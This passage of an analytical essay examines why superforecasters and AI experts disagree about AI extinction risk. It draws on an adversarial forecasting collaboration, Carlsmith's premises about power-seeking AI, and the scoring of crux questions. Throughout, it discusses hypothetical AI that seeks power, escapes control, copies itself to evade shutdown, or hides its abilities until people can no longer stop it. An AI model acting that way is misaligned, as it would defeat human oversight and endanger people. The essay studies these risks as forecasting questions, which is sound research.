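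The tournament offers one way to estimate how much missing facts could matter. When superforecasters assumed that AGI, or AI with a comparably large effect on the economy, would exist by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100. Four times 0.38% is about 1.5%, which would close a little under half of the gap in percentage points if the experts' estimate stayed at 3%. But the experts' estimate would probably have risen too under the same assumption, so this calculation likely overstates how much of the gap missing facts could explain. It also requires superforecasters to be certain that such AI will exist by 2070, which a few benchmark scores wouldn't justify.

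McCluskey guessed at a similar fraction. He attributed about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century to disagreement about how powerful it would become. He didn't calculate this figure from the forecasts, and it concerns impact in general, not extinction. But both figures suggest that better information about AI progress could have moved the superforecasters substantially and still left them well below the experts.

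Benchmark results show that AI has advanced much faster than the superforecasters expected. The institute could test whether this error explains their low estimates by asking the same superforecasters for new estimates of the risk of AI extinction by 2100. If their median stayed near 0.38%, wrong beliefs about the pace of AI would be very unlikely to explain why it was low.

### Judgement that specialists can't pass on

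A superforecaster who knows the arguments and has seen the latest results may still lack knowledge that a specialist has gained from experience. Someone who has trained AI systems for ten years may have a sense of which failures are easy to fix and which keep returning in new forms. Eighty hours of reading would not provide that sense, and discussion in a comment thread might not reveal that it was missing.

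McCluskey had the impression that the most general AI systems had overtaken people in about 10% of human cognition by 2022, up from less than 1% a decade earlier, and that the share was growing at an increasing rate. This impression was one of his main reasons for taking AI seriously, but he hadn't managed to turn it into solid evidence. He also said that reciprocal scoring may have discouraged people from using evidence that is hard to explain or verify.

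Specialists sometimes withheld reasons they could have given. Ume, in the concerned group, thought that developers could reach superintelligence by cleverly combining existing methods, provided that computing power kept growing. Gus and other skeptics expected it to require new conceptual breakthroughs. More detail from a specialist might have persuaded someone, but Ume wasn't comfortable giving much more in a relatively public setting, so skeptics could only decide how far to trust Ume's judgement.

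A superforecaster who has no access to a specialist's reasons might sensibly give some weight to the specialist's conclusion. We do this with doctors and pilots, who have good track records, but there is no comparable record for forecasts of AI extinction. The accuracy study gives only limited support for deferring to specialists on shorter-term questions. If years in a field gave people a general advantage that they couldn't explain, experts should have beaten superforecasters on questions in their own fields, and overall they didn't. Experts did do better on the AI benchmarks, which may be the most relevant questions, but four closely related results are a small basis for trusting them about an event decades away.

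Specialists also disagree with each other. Two of the 11 skeptics in the collaboration were domain experts, so people with specialist training can still give an estimate below 1%. Two people are too few to represent AI specialists as a whole, and the institute chose them because their estimates were low. Severin Field surveyed a broader group of 111 AI experts about AI safety for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control.

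Field's results also give some support to Alexander's suspicion. Only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, a central idea in the case for AI risk, and the least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Evidently, people can work in AI without knowing the arguments about extinction, so a tournament that recruited AI researchers would not necessarily have recruited people who could explain those arguments.

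Learning about these ideas may make people worried, but people who already worry about AI also have more reason to read about its dangers and are more likely to pick up the vocabulary. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations. The collaboration comes closer, because the skeptics argued about instrumental convergence for weeks and mostly remained unconvinced. This suggests that much of the correlation in Field's survey may come from worried people seeking out the ideas, though given how the institute chose the skeptics, it doesn't show that the ideas persuade nobody.

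Knowledge might also affect people differently depending on what they learn. A researcher who finds that AI systems often behave in unintended ways may become more worried, while one who spends years trying to make them complete simple tasks may become less so. McCluskey thought that changes of mind among leading AI researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, were stronger evidence than anything in the tournament. Both had worked on neural networks for decades before they began to warn the public about extinction in 2023. Their warnings are a good reason for a generalist to reconsider a very low estimate, since their knowledge of AI did not come only from stories about its dangers. But Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them for the same research, was still dismissing the threat in 2023, so a superforecaster who wanted to defer to the most experienced researchers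 would first have had to decide which of them to believe.

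## The case that the groups start from different assumptions

Two people can know the same facts and understand each other's arguments, yet give very different forecasts because they start from different views of how the world usually works. Rosenberg and colleagues found signs of this throughout the collaboration, and also found that the groups disagreed about when AI would become dangerous. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was significant evidence for both explanations.

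The evidence about starting assumptions comes mostly from what participants wrote and said to each other. Rosenberg and colleagues did not attempt a detailed analysis of anyone's general outlook. They say they don't know why the two groups' outlooks differ, though they mention professional training, personality and social incentives as possible reasons. "Worldview" could easily become a label for any disagreement that other explanations don't account for. To be useful, a worldview explanation has to identify particular assumptions and show how they lead to the forecasts.

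### Which past cases count

Forecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in comparable past cases. The skeptics mostly looked at humanity's past. They argued that inventing a technology, persuading people to use it and changing society around it take a long time, and that events rarely follow a theory. *Homo sapiens* has survived for roughly 300,000 years. If we knew nothing else, the chance of extinction in the 77 years from 2023 to 2100 would be about 1 in 4,000, or 0.03%. That is not far from the skeptics' initial median of 0.1%.

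The concerned group started from what happened to other species when humans arrived. Large mammals died out on most continents, and so did other human species. If AI becomes much more capable than people, people will be in the same position, and their 300,000 years of survival without such a competitor will be a poor guide to the risk.

This comparison does not lead to a single answer either, because humans wiped out some species and ignored others. Claire, a skeptic, pointed out that people mostly leave ants alone, and Blake said no society had tried to hunt down every last cockroach. A forecaster still has to decide whether AI would treat people like the species humans wiped out or the ones they ignored.

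According to Rosenberg and colleagues, both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that had lasted so long, while the concerned group thought it was that people would keep surviving alongside something much smarter than themselves.

In a video call with Blake, a concerned participant called Wesley didn't reject the base rate, and agreed that only something extraordinary could end humanity. But Wesley thought that a new kind of being, as far ahead of people as people are of chimpanzees, would be extraordinary enough. Suppose very clever aliens landed on Earth, found oxygen poisonous and wanted a different atmosphere. Blake might still expect people to survive, in which case the two disagreed about how hard humans are to kill. If the aliens would terrify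 Blake, the disagreement was about whether AI would be like them.

When Wesley asked whether very capable AI would turn out to be harmless or would just arrive after 2100, Blake discounted neither possibility. Blake also objected to the deadline, comparing it to a prediction that a car will crash between mile marker 1 and mile marker 1.1. Blake found it suspicious that such a short period happened to match the lifetimes of people now alive.

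Blake then said that existing safeguards did not look sufficient and that better ones might not come in time. Blake admitted that this might seem inconsistent with a forecast of about one in a thousand. Wesley couldn't see how those beliefs led to such a low number. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for a million possibilities nobody had thought of. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" If nobody can foresee what will happen, it isn't obvious why people should survive in nearly all the unforeseen futures.

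### Default success and default failure

Teshi, in the concerned group, called these two ways of treating unexamined futures default-success and default-failure reasoning. In default-success reasoning, the forecaster assumes that people survive unless a series of things goes wrong, then lists the steps to extinction and multiplies their probabilities. In default-failure reasoning, the forecaster assumes that people die out unless a series of things goes right, then lists the steps to survival, multiplies their probabilities and subtracts the result from 1.

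Some invented numbers show how much this choice matters. Suppose one forecaster assumes that extinction requires four steps: someone builds an AI much more capable than people, its goals conflict with ours, it escapes control, and it kills everyone. If each step has a probability of 30%, the risk is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8%. Now suppose another forecaster assumes that survival requires three steps: researchers learn how to give AI safe goals, every leading developer uses the method, and governments stop anyone who doesn't. If each of these has a probability of 80%, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so the risk is about 49%. The second estimate is about 60 times the first, although neither forecaster used an extreme probability for any step.

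These two estimates contradict each other if the steps are all necessary. The risk is at most 0.8% if extinction requires all four of its steps, and at least 49% if survival requires all three of its steps. But each list may describe only one route to its outcome. An AI might kill everyone by accident without escaping control, in which case 0.8% is only a minimum. People would also survive if nobody built a powerful AI, in which case 49% is only a maximum. Someone could then accept both calculations and conclude only that the risk is between 0.8% and 49%. To defend either end of that range, a forecaster has to show that there are few other routes to the same outcome.

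Multiplying also works only if the forecaster estimates each step's probability assuming that the earlier steps have happened. For four steps A, B, C and D, the formula is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C). A forecaster who multiplies separate estimates of 30% for each step is assuming that the steps are independent. They probably aren't, since an AI clever enough to escape control is also more likely to be able to kill people.

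Suppose that the first step to extinction still has a probability of 30%, but each later step has a probability of 80% once the earlier ones have happened. The risk then rises from 0.8% to 15%. The steps to survival are probably related too, because a world careful enough to solve the technical problem is more likely to regulate AI well. If the first step to survival stays at 80% and the other two rise to 95%, the risk falls from 49% to 28%, which is less than twice the 15% estimate.

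Some participants did reason in these ways. Three skeptics said their main disagreement with the concerned group was about the length of the chain leading to extinction. Yael, on the concerned side, gave "Non-extinction looks conjunctive" as one of the best arguments for worry, after giving the reverse, that extinction looks conjunctive, as one of the best arguments for the skeptics.

### Carlsmith's six premises

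Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which he first circulated in 2021 as an analyst at Open Philanthropy, lays out the best-known argument of this type. The argument concerns AI systems that can plan, understand their own situation, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. Carlsmith breaks the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

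Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 for a review of the report by superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment. They first gave their forecasts alone, then challenged each other on a shared platform and made final changes in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In this table, the running products are the probabilities that a premise and all the earlier ones are true:

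| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Running product, Carlsmith | Running product, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 52% | 72% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 58% | 21% | 42% |
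| Some systems seek power and do at least $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 14% | 10% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 5% | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith did. Even when the fourth is included, the combined probabilities are fairly close, at 10% for the superforecasters and 14% for Carlsmith. Most of the disagreement is about whether AI systems that had already done enormous damage would go on to take power from everyone. Carlsmith put the probability of this at 40%, and the superforecasters put it at 5%.

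The superforecasters accepted much of the theory of power-seeking AI, which had little direct evidence behind it in 2023, so a general distrust of theory doesn't explain this pattern well. They seem to have assumed instead that people would respond to a disaster and contain it. In his report, Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously, noting that nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power and that people have largely avoided human cloning. But he warns that containment could fail if AI improved very quickly, if safer systems cost more than their competitors, or if dangerous systems behaved well until people could no longer stop them.

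The last premise is partly a question of values. Someone might think losing control to AI would not be an existential catastrophe if the AI then created a good future. If the superforecasters had agreed with Carlsmith's 95% here, their product would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%, so this disagreement matters less than the one about disempowerment.

When superforecasters gave a probability for the whole argument, their median was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the premises. The gap could be a statistical effect, because different people may be at the median for different premises. It could also mean that breaking an argument into steps makes people's estimates too low. One skeptic in the collaboration had also got a much lower number from Carlsmith's steps than from a direct estimate. Combining different people's medians can't explain that gap, because both estimates came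 from one person, but rounding might.

Critics call this problem the multiple-stage fallacy. When estimating a step, people may forget to assume that the earlier premises are true, or may be reluctant to call the step almost certain. A forecaster who never goes above 90% for any step can't get more than 53% from six steps, however strong the argument is. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the AI safety researcher Nate Soares wrote that Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

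Replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith wrote that an argument that isn't split into steps can hide how many things have to be true. He added an appendix that restates the case with fewer premises and also in terms of what has to happen for people to avoid catastrophe. The number of steps is partly a matter of choice. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) covers much the same argument but adds a separate claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training. Adding such a step should leave the final probability unchanged, because the later steps are more likely if it is true. If the final probability falls each time someone adds a step, the forecaster isn't raising the probabilities of the later steps enough.

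The superforecasters' reviews barely changed Carlsmith's mind. He became somewhat more skeptical of his own view, reasoning that higher numbers from them would have made him more confident. He suspected that much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give each consideration rather than which considerations mattered. We would expect roughly this if the two sides started from different assumptions, but we would also expect it if they judged AI itself differently.

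### Very small probabilities and flawed arguments

Long chains of steps push estimates towards zero, and some skeptics began very close to it. The lowest initial forecast in the collaboration was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why it is so hard to justify a number like this. An argument that a catastrophe is very unlikely gives its probability only on the assumption that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

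P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Their example also uses an estimate of one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million, which is a thousand times the original estimate. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

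The chance of error is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Many papers with serious flaws are never retracted. And a forecast about society in 2100 has much less tested science behind it than a typical medical paper.

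The skeptic who forecast one in a billion had meant to enter one in a million, but even that is hard to defend. If there is a 10% chance that the case for safety is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the total risk is at least 0.1%. That is a thousand times the corrected forecast and equal to the skeptics' initial median.

The argument is much less effective against an estimate that is already around 0.1%. To reach the concerned group's final median of 20% this way, a skeptic would have to accept something like a 50% chance that the case for safety is flawed and a 40% chance of catastrophe if it is. Most skeptics would reject those numbers because of what they believe about AI and human resilience, and the formula doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

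Very high estimates should come down, and very low ones should go up, because the arguments behind them may be flawed. An estimate of 20% may already allow for this. A forecaster could reach that figure while thinking that the theory of power-seeking AI is probably false. If there is a 30% chance that the theory is right, a 65% chance of catastrophe if it is right and a 1% chance if it is wrong, the total is about 20%.

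Skeptics who distrust long arguments for danger should also distrust long arguments for safety. Ord and colleagues discuss a paper on whether a particle accelerator could turn the Earth into an exotic form of matter. The paper put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation, using an argument with around 30 steps. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives about a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. Skeptics might reply that survival is the normal state of affairs and needs no argument, but that assumes the past will still be a good guide once AI is much more capable than people, which could be wrong too.

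One objection is that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. This resembles Hansson's check for an equally plausible opposite effect. The concerned group offers a mechanism by which AI could cause catastrophe, and thinks it makes catastrophe more likely than an accidental rescue.

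### Forecasts for the next thousand years

Some of the disagreement about 2100 may really be about dates. The survey of long-term outcomes asked about the same six bad outcomes, from extinction to widespread misery, over the next thousand years as well as before 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues report these medians:

| At least one bad outcome | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
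| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None within 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The bottom row implies that the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the skeptics 30%. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100. The skeptics put more of it in the following century and expected about 2% to 3% per century after that. Rodriguez found this striking because the skeptics seemed to expect things to take longer to go wrong, rather than to go well. She thought both groups might therefore want many of the same precautions.

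The two groups agree less than their similar totals suggest. At least three-quarters of the concerned group gave a lower chance of avoiding all six outcomes than the median skeptic did. The skeptics' medians for the three periods add up to almost 40%, although their answer to the last question implies only 30%. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over even a tenth of this time, so the similar totals may mean only that both groups were very unsure.

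The six outcomes also cover far more than extinction. For the period before 2100, extinction made up about 44% of the concerned group's total but less than 1% of the skeptics'. If those shares stayed the same for a thousand years, the chance of extinction would be about 18% for the concerned group and 0.2% for the skeptics. Extinction's share of the skeptics' total might well rise as AI became more powerful, but the institute did not ask about extinction separately for the later periods. The groups therefore agree about whether AI is likely to cause serious harm eventually, but most of their disagreement about extinction remains.

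Both groups expected AI to pass the survey's 95% threshold for powerful AI by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the skeptics and 88% in the concerned group. The institute also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants did not think such a change would necessarily be bad.

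The skeptics gave several reasons for expecting powerful AI by 2100 but no change in who runs the world for another 350 years. The remaining 5% of mental work might matter a great deal, as the last few problems with self-driving cars did. AI might also be much worse at physical work than at mental work, and it would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Governments or companies might decide not to use it widely, or it might remain a tool, as the internet has. Karger suspected that the two groups had different ideas of how capable an AI would be once it passed the 95% threshold. If so, they agree less about powerful AI than their forecasts suggest.

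Timing seems to explain only part of the disagreement. A rough test is whether skeptical forecasters who assume that advanced AI will arrive early give estimates close to the concerned group's. According to Carlsmith, the superforecasters who reviewed his report gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200, assuming that artificial general intelligence existed by 2070. This is much higher than their 1% for power-seeking AI by 2070, so timing matters, but it is less than a third of the concerned group's 20%, even though the 20% covers a century less and does not assume that such AI will exist.

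### Disagreement about causes

Public debates about AI risk seem to involve a similar disagreement. *Why They Disagree*, a December 2025 working paper by researchers at the business school INSEAD, examines arguments made in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. The researchers used several language models to sort the arguments into claims about definitions, facts, causes and morals. They found that disagreement about existential risk came mainly from causal claims about design and emergence in complex systems, and that moral values played no significant part. Roughly, one side expects engineers to determine how a complex system behaves, while the other expects it to behave in ways nobody designed.

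This makes it less likely that worried people simply care more about safety or future generations. It also fits the collaboration, where participants argued about whether training would give AI human values and whether institutions would react in time. But a disagreement about design and emergence is narrower than a difference in general worldview. Someone could think societies usually recover from disasters and still expect engineers to lose control of AI.

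The podcast guests disagreed about whether theories of employment based on past technologies would still apply. That is closer to the argument about base rates in the collaboration, though it is not about extinction.

The study also covers only what people said in public. A guest who feared AI because of a vivid story would probably still defend that fear with claims about causes. The study is therefore good evidence about which claims divide the two sides, but weak evidence about why anyone came to believe them.

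### Whether relying on untested theory is possibilistic

The concerned group gave more weight than the skeptics to theoretical arguments with several steps. Blake thought that theories usually don't hold up in reality unless they have a solid basis, such as mathematics. Stella, a concerned participant summarising the skeptics' case, wrote that long arguments built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" have often been wrong. A critic could go further and say that relying on untested theory is a more respectable form of possibilism. The theory of power-seeking AI can show that a disaster makes sense, but until someone tests the theory, nobody knows what probability to give that disaster. A forecaster who gives it 30% because they can't refute the theory is reporting plausibility, in Lohn's sense, as probability.

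But a forecaster has to give the theory some probability, and ignoring it amounts to choosing a number near zero, which would be a confident claim about something nobody has tested. A forecaster can instead use the formula that Ord and colleagues apply to flawed arguments, and weight the theory by how likely it is to be true.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) defends acting on rough numbers of this kind. Its main comparison is with the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986. They also had no large statistical trials to rely on. People who manage risks often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities, because doing nothing is also a choice. The paper also considers the objection that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify banning almost anything, and replies that this doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people give are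 far from tiny. That reply won't persuade a skeptic who thinks those probabilities are much too high. The *Challenger* comparison is stronger, but it is about when to act, and an estimate can justify delaying a launch without being accurate.

A forecaster who weighs a theory by how likely it is to be true is judging the danger by its probability, so the reasoning is not possibilistic. The estimate could still be too high if the theory seems likely only because the disaster is vivid. A forecaster with that bias would probably give weight to untested theories of disaster and little to equally untested theories in which AI turns out well. The concerned group gave the survey's best outcome a 38% chance, which counts against this bias. A biased forecaster would also keep believing the theory after its predictions failed, but this can be checked only if the theory predicts something observable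 well before 2100.

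## The crux questions: how they were scored and what they show

The collaboration's cruxes were meant to provide early observations of this kind. For each one, participants gave the probability that the answer would be yes, and their probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 if it was. A crux is useful if it has a reasonable chance of going either way and the answer would change the estimate a lot. If an AI killed a million people next year, almost everyone would become more worried, but someone who thinks that is nearly impossible doesn't expect to learn much by waiting to see whether it happens.

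The institute scored each crux question in two ways. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own estimate. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should narrow or widen the gap between two people's estimates.

### Scoring one person's answers

If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the crux, the formula for value of information is:

P(C) × KL(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U|not C), P(U))

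P(U|C) is the person's estimate of the risk if the answer is yes, and P(U|not C) is their estimate if it is no. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a new estimate q and an old estimate p, using logarithms to base 10, it is:

KL(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This comes from a scoring rule that grades forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. KL(q, p) is how much better someone should expect to score by forecasting q instead of p, if q is right. It is zero when q and p are equal.

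Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't follows from these numbers, because the two later estimates have to average 20%. It is (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28)/0.65, or 15.7%. The calculation then goes as follows:

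- For a yes, KL(0.28, 0.20) is 0.00797.
- For a no, KL(0.157, 0.20) is 0.00267.
- Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267, or about 0.0045.

To interpret that number, we compare it with the value of knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, which is the most Alice could learn. That value is 0.20 × log(1/0.20) + 0.80 × log(1/0.80), or about 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of the maximum. This is a typical score for the concerned group's best cruxes.

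The maximum score is much lower for people who are nearly certain, at about 0.24 for someone at 25% and 0.0034 for someone at 0.1%. Rosenberg and colleagues say they chose logarithms because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than a change from 15% to 18%. But the raw score still gives the second change almost nine times the weight of the first. The first change counts for more only when each score is taken as a share of the person's maximum, at 4.9% against 0.8%. Shares of the maximum are therefore better than raw scores for comparing skeptics with concerned participants.

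A crux can also have no value for someone whose forecast it wouldn't change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, which contains the study's data and code, uses Eve as an example. Eve put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, and gave a 15% chance that cyberattacks using AI would become as costly and harmful as one of the cruxes described. Eve's estimate of the risk would have been 3% whether or not they did.

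Six of the 37 questions had no value for the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. Many participants saw no clear connection between growth and AI risk, and some pointed out that growth had been that fast in the late 1990s. Another of the six was whether the US government would require developers to test AI systems before deployment.

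Poor wording may explain some of the other zeros. Both groups thought instrumental convergence mattered, but neither group's median participant would have changed their estimate after four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it. Ume, in the concerned group, thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Wesley, in the same group, said the answer depended so heavily on who was judging that the forecast was almost meaningless.

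### Scoring a disagreement

To measure how far apart two people are, the institute adds the KL divergence in both directions. If their estimates are a and b, their disagreement is:

D(a, b) = KL(a, b) + KL(b, a)

Value of discrimination is their disagreement now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer:

D now − [P(C) × D if yes + P(not C) × D if no]

A positive result means the two people should end up closer together, and a negative result means further apart. They usually disagree about P(C) too, so the institute combines their probabilities by converting each one to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability.

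A crux narrows a disagreement most when people disagree about whether something will happen but agree on what it would mean. In another of the institute's examples, one person is 99% sure that AGI is coming and puts the risk of doom at 60%. The other puts both AGI and doom at 1%, but would also put the risk of doom at 60% if AGI arrived. Learning whether AGI arrives removes about 40% of their disagreement, on average.

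None of the collaboration's cruxes did nearly as well for the typical pair. The best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Of the cruxes due by 2030, a version of this question would narrow the disagreement most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

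Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, in the concerned group. Theirs was the median result when the institute ranked all the pairs by the percentage of disagreement the question would remove. They gave these forecasts:

| | Blake | Yael |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15.0% | 31.5% |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% |
| Risk if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% |
| Risk if no | 0.196% | 19.4% |

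Blake's odds of a yes are 0.15/0.85, or 0.176, and Yael's are 0.315/0.685, or 0.460. The square root of their product is 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. On the log scale, their disagreement is 0.493 now, 0.696 if the answer is yes and 0.401 if it is no. The expected disagreement is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is roughly 0.026 lower than now, which the institute calculates as a 5.35% reduction.

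The institute also says the gap between them should fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. It seems to have taken 5.35% off 22.7, although that percentage applies to the log scale. In percentage points, the gap would be about 30.3 if the answer is yes and 19.2 if it is no. The expected gap is therefore 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7. That is a reduction of about 1.0 point, not 1.2, which makes little difference to the conclusion.

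The crux narrows the disagreement on average only because Blake thinks a yes is less likely than Yael does, and the institute's method averages their two probabilities. Weighted by Yael's own 31.5% chance of a yes, Yael's two later estimates average 22.9%, the same as the current estimate, as they must if Yael is consistent. Yael therefore has no reason to expect the gap in percentage points to shrink. If we use Blake's 15% instead, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points.

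If evaluators find these abilities, Blake and Yael will be further apart than when they started, because most of their disagreement is about what would follow from such a finding.

Other pairs would converge much more. Riley, in the concerned group, thought a yes was 55% likely, and Flint, a skeptic, gave it 1%. Riley's estimate of the risk would rise from 30% to 35% after a yes or fall to 23.9% after a no, while Flint's would stay close to 1.1% either way. The question would remove 23% of their disagreement in expectation, because they disagree so strongly about how likely a yes is.

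### The crux that would widen the gap

The most divisive question was whether at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) would say by 2030 that their estimate of AI risk had halved. The median pair was Riley and Claire, who was a skeptic. Riley put the chance of a yes at 20%, and would lower a 30% estimate to 15% after a yes or raise it to 33.8% after a no. Claire put the chance of a yes at 1% and would keep an estimate of 0.0000001% either way.

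Their combined probability of a yes is about 4.8%, so a no has far more weight. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that the disagreement should grow by 10.33%, and the gap from 30 points to 33.1. They seem to have used the same conversion as before; direct weighting gives about 32.9. Claire's tiny estimate matches one that a skeptic later corrected to one in a million. With that correction, the increase on the log scale would be about 10.8%, so the mistake makes little difference.

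This question has a negative score, but its answer could bring Riley and Claire much closer together. If the researchers halved their estimates, the gap between Riley and Claire would also halve, to 15 points. The score is negative mainly because Claire thinks the researchers are so unlikely to do this.

The METR question scores well for almost the opposite reason. Skeptics expected a no to both questions. Most of the concerned group will be somewhat reassured if evaluators find no dangerous abilities, but the group will be slightly more worried if the answer to the other question is no and the researchers don't change their minds. Whether a crux counts as convergent or divergent can therefore depend largely on which answer the skeptics expect.

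### What would change the concerned group's estimates

These were the most informative questions due by 2030 for the concerned group. The last column is the median value of information as a percentage of each person's maximum:

| Crux | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
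| At least two of the US, China, the EU and Russia are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
| Evaluators find replication, resource acquisition and evasion (one-hour forecast) | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| The same question (ten-minute forecast) | 40% | 20% | 12% | 1.74% |
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 23.8% | 1.51% |

The medians in a row may come from different people, which is why the group's initial median on the METR question was 25%, but the medians of its ten-minute forecasts were 20% after a yes and 12% after a no. One consistent person could not expect their estimate to fall whether the answer was yes or no.

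The median concerned participant would still be at 22.8% if evaluators found none of the three abilities by 2030. Most of the concerned group predicted that answer, so the small fall doesn't show that their estimates are independent of evidence. Someone who already thinks a no is 75% likely can't consistently plan to lower their estimate very much after getting one. For a no to take them from 25% to 10%, a yes would have to take them to 70%. It is still reasonable to ask why a yes wouldn't alarm the concerned group more.

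Concerned participants also disagreed about whether a yes would be bad news. In the one-hour version, eight of the 11 would have raised their estimates and three would have lowered them. Zoe thought it would be reassuring if evaluators were good enough to catch such behaviour. Ume would have gone from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a powerful AI with hostile aims would probably either take over or hide its abilities, so one that showed them openly would most likely be safe.

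The alignment question would change the median estimate much more, lowering it to 2% if experts agreed that there was a theoretical solution. Such a solution would not make catastrophe impossible, because a developer could ignore it or apply it badly. Someone who judged the danger only by the worst possible outcome would therefore have little reason to lower their estimate so much. This is evidence against the charge of possibilistic reasoning, although the reduction is hypothetical.

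However, the concerned group would have chosen the experts who decided whether the solution was good enough. The question about alignment researchers also depended on people the group already trusted. In both cases, the concerned participants named a judgement that would reassure them, but not the observations that would lead the experts to make it.

Another, more technical question was whether researchers would build a language model that never described violence, whatever the prompt, and still performed well on other tasks. They would have to show this with theoretical reasoning as well as tests. The median concerned participant gave this a 10% chance, and would put the risk at 8% if it happened. Several said the theoretical part mattered most, because it would mean researchers understood language models far better than they did in 2023. This condition depends less on what a particular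 group thinks, but it is also hard to meet.

The most informative question for the concerned group was whether world output in any year would exceed the previous record by more than 15%. It would not resolve until 2070. Its median value was 8.9% of the maximum, but participants disagreed about which answer would be worse. Vincent, in the concerned group, would put the risk at 60% if such growth happened and 13.9% if it didn't, because the growth would mean that AI was very powerful. Stella, in the same group, gave 1% and 19.8%. The question counted only production under human control, so Stella reasoned that such growth would show that people had learned to control powerful AI.

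Across both groups, ten people would be more worried by such growth, eight would be less worried and four would be unmoved. Vincent's and Stella's arguments are both reasonable, and news of an economic boom would raise one's estimate and lower the other's.

### What would change the skeptics' estimates

The skeptics' most informative questions were different:

| Crux | Chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Share of maximum |
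|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tournament's median superforecaster puts AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Top superforecasters think technology capable of causing human extinction is at least 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |
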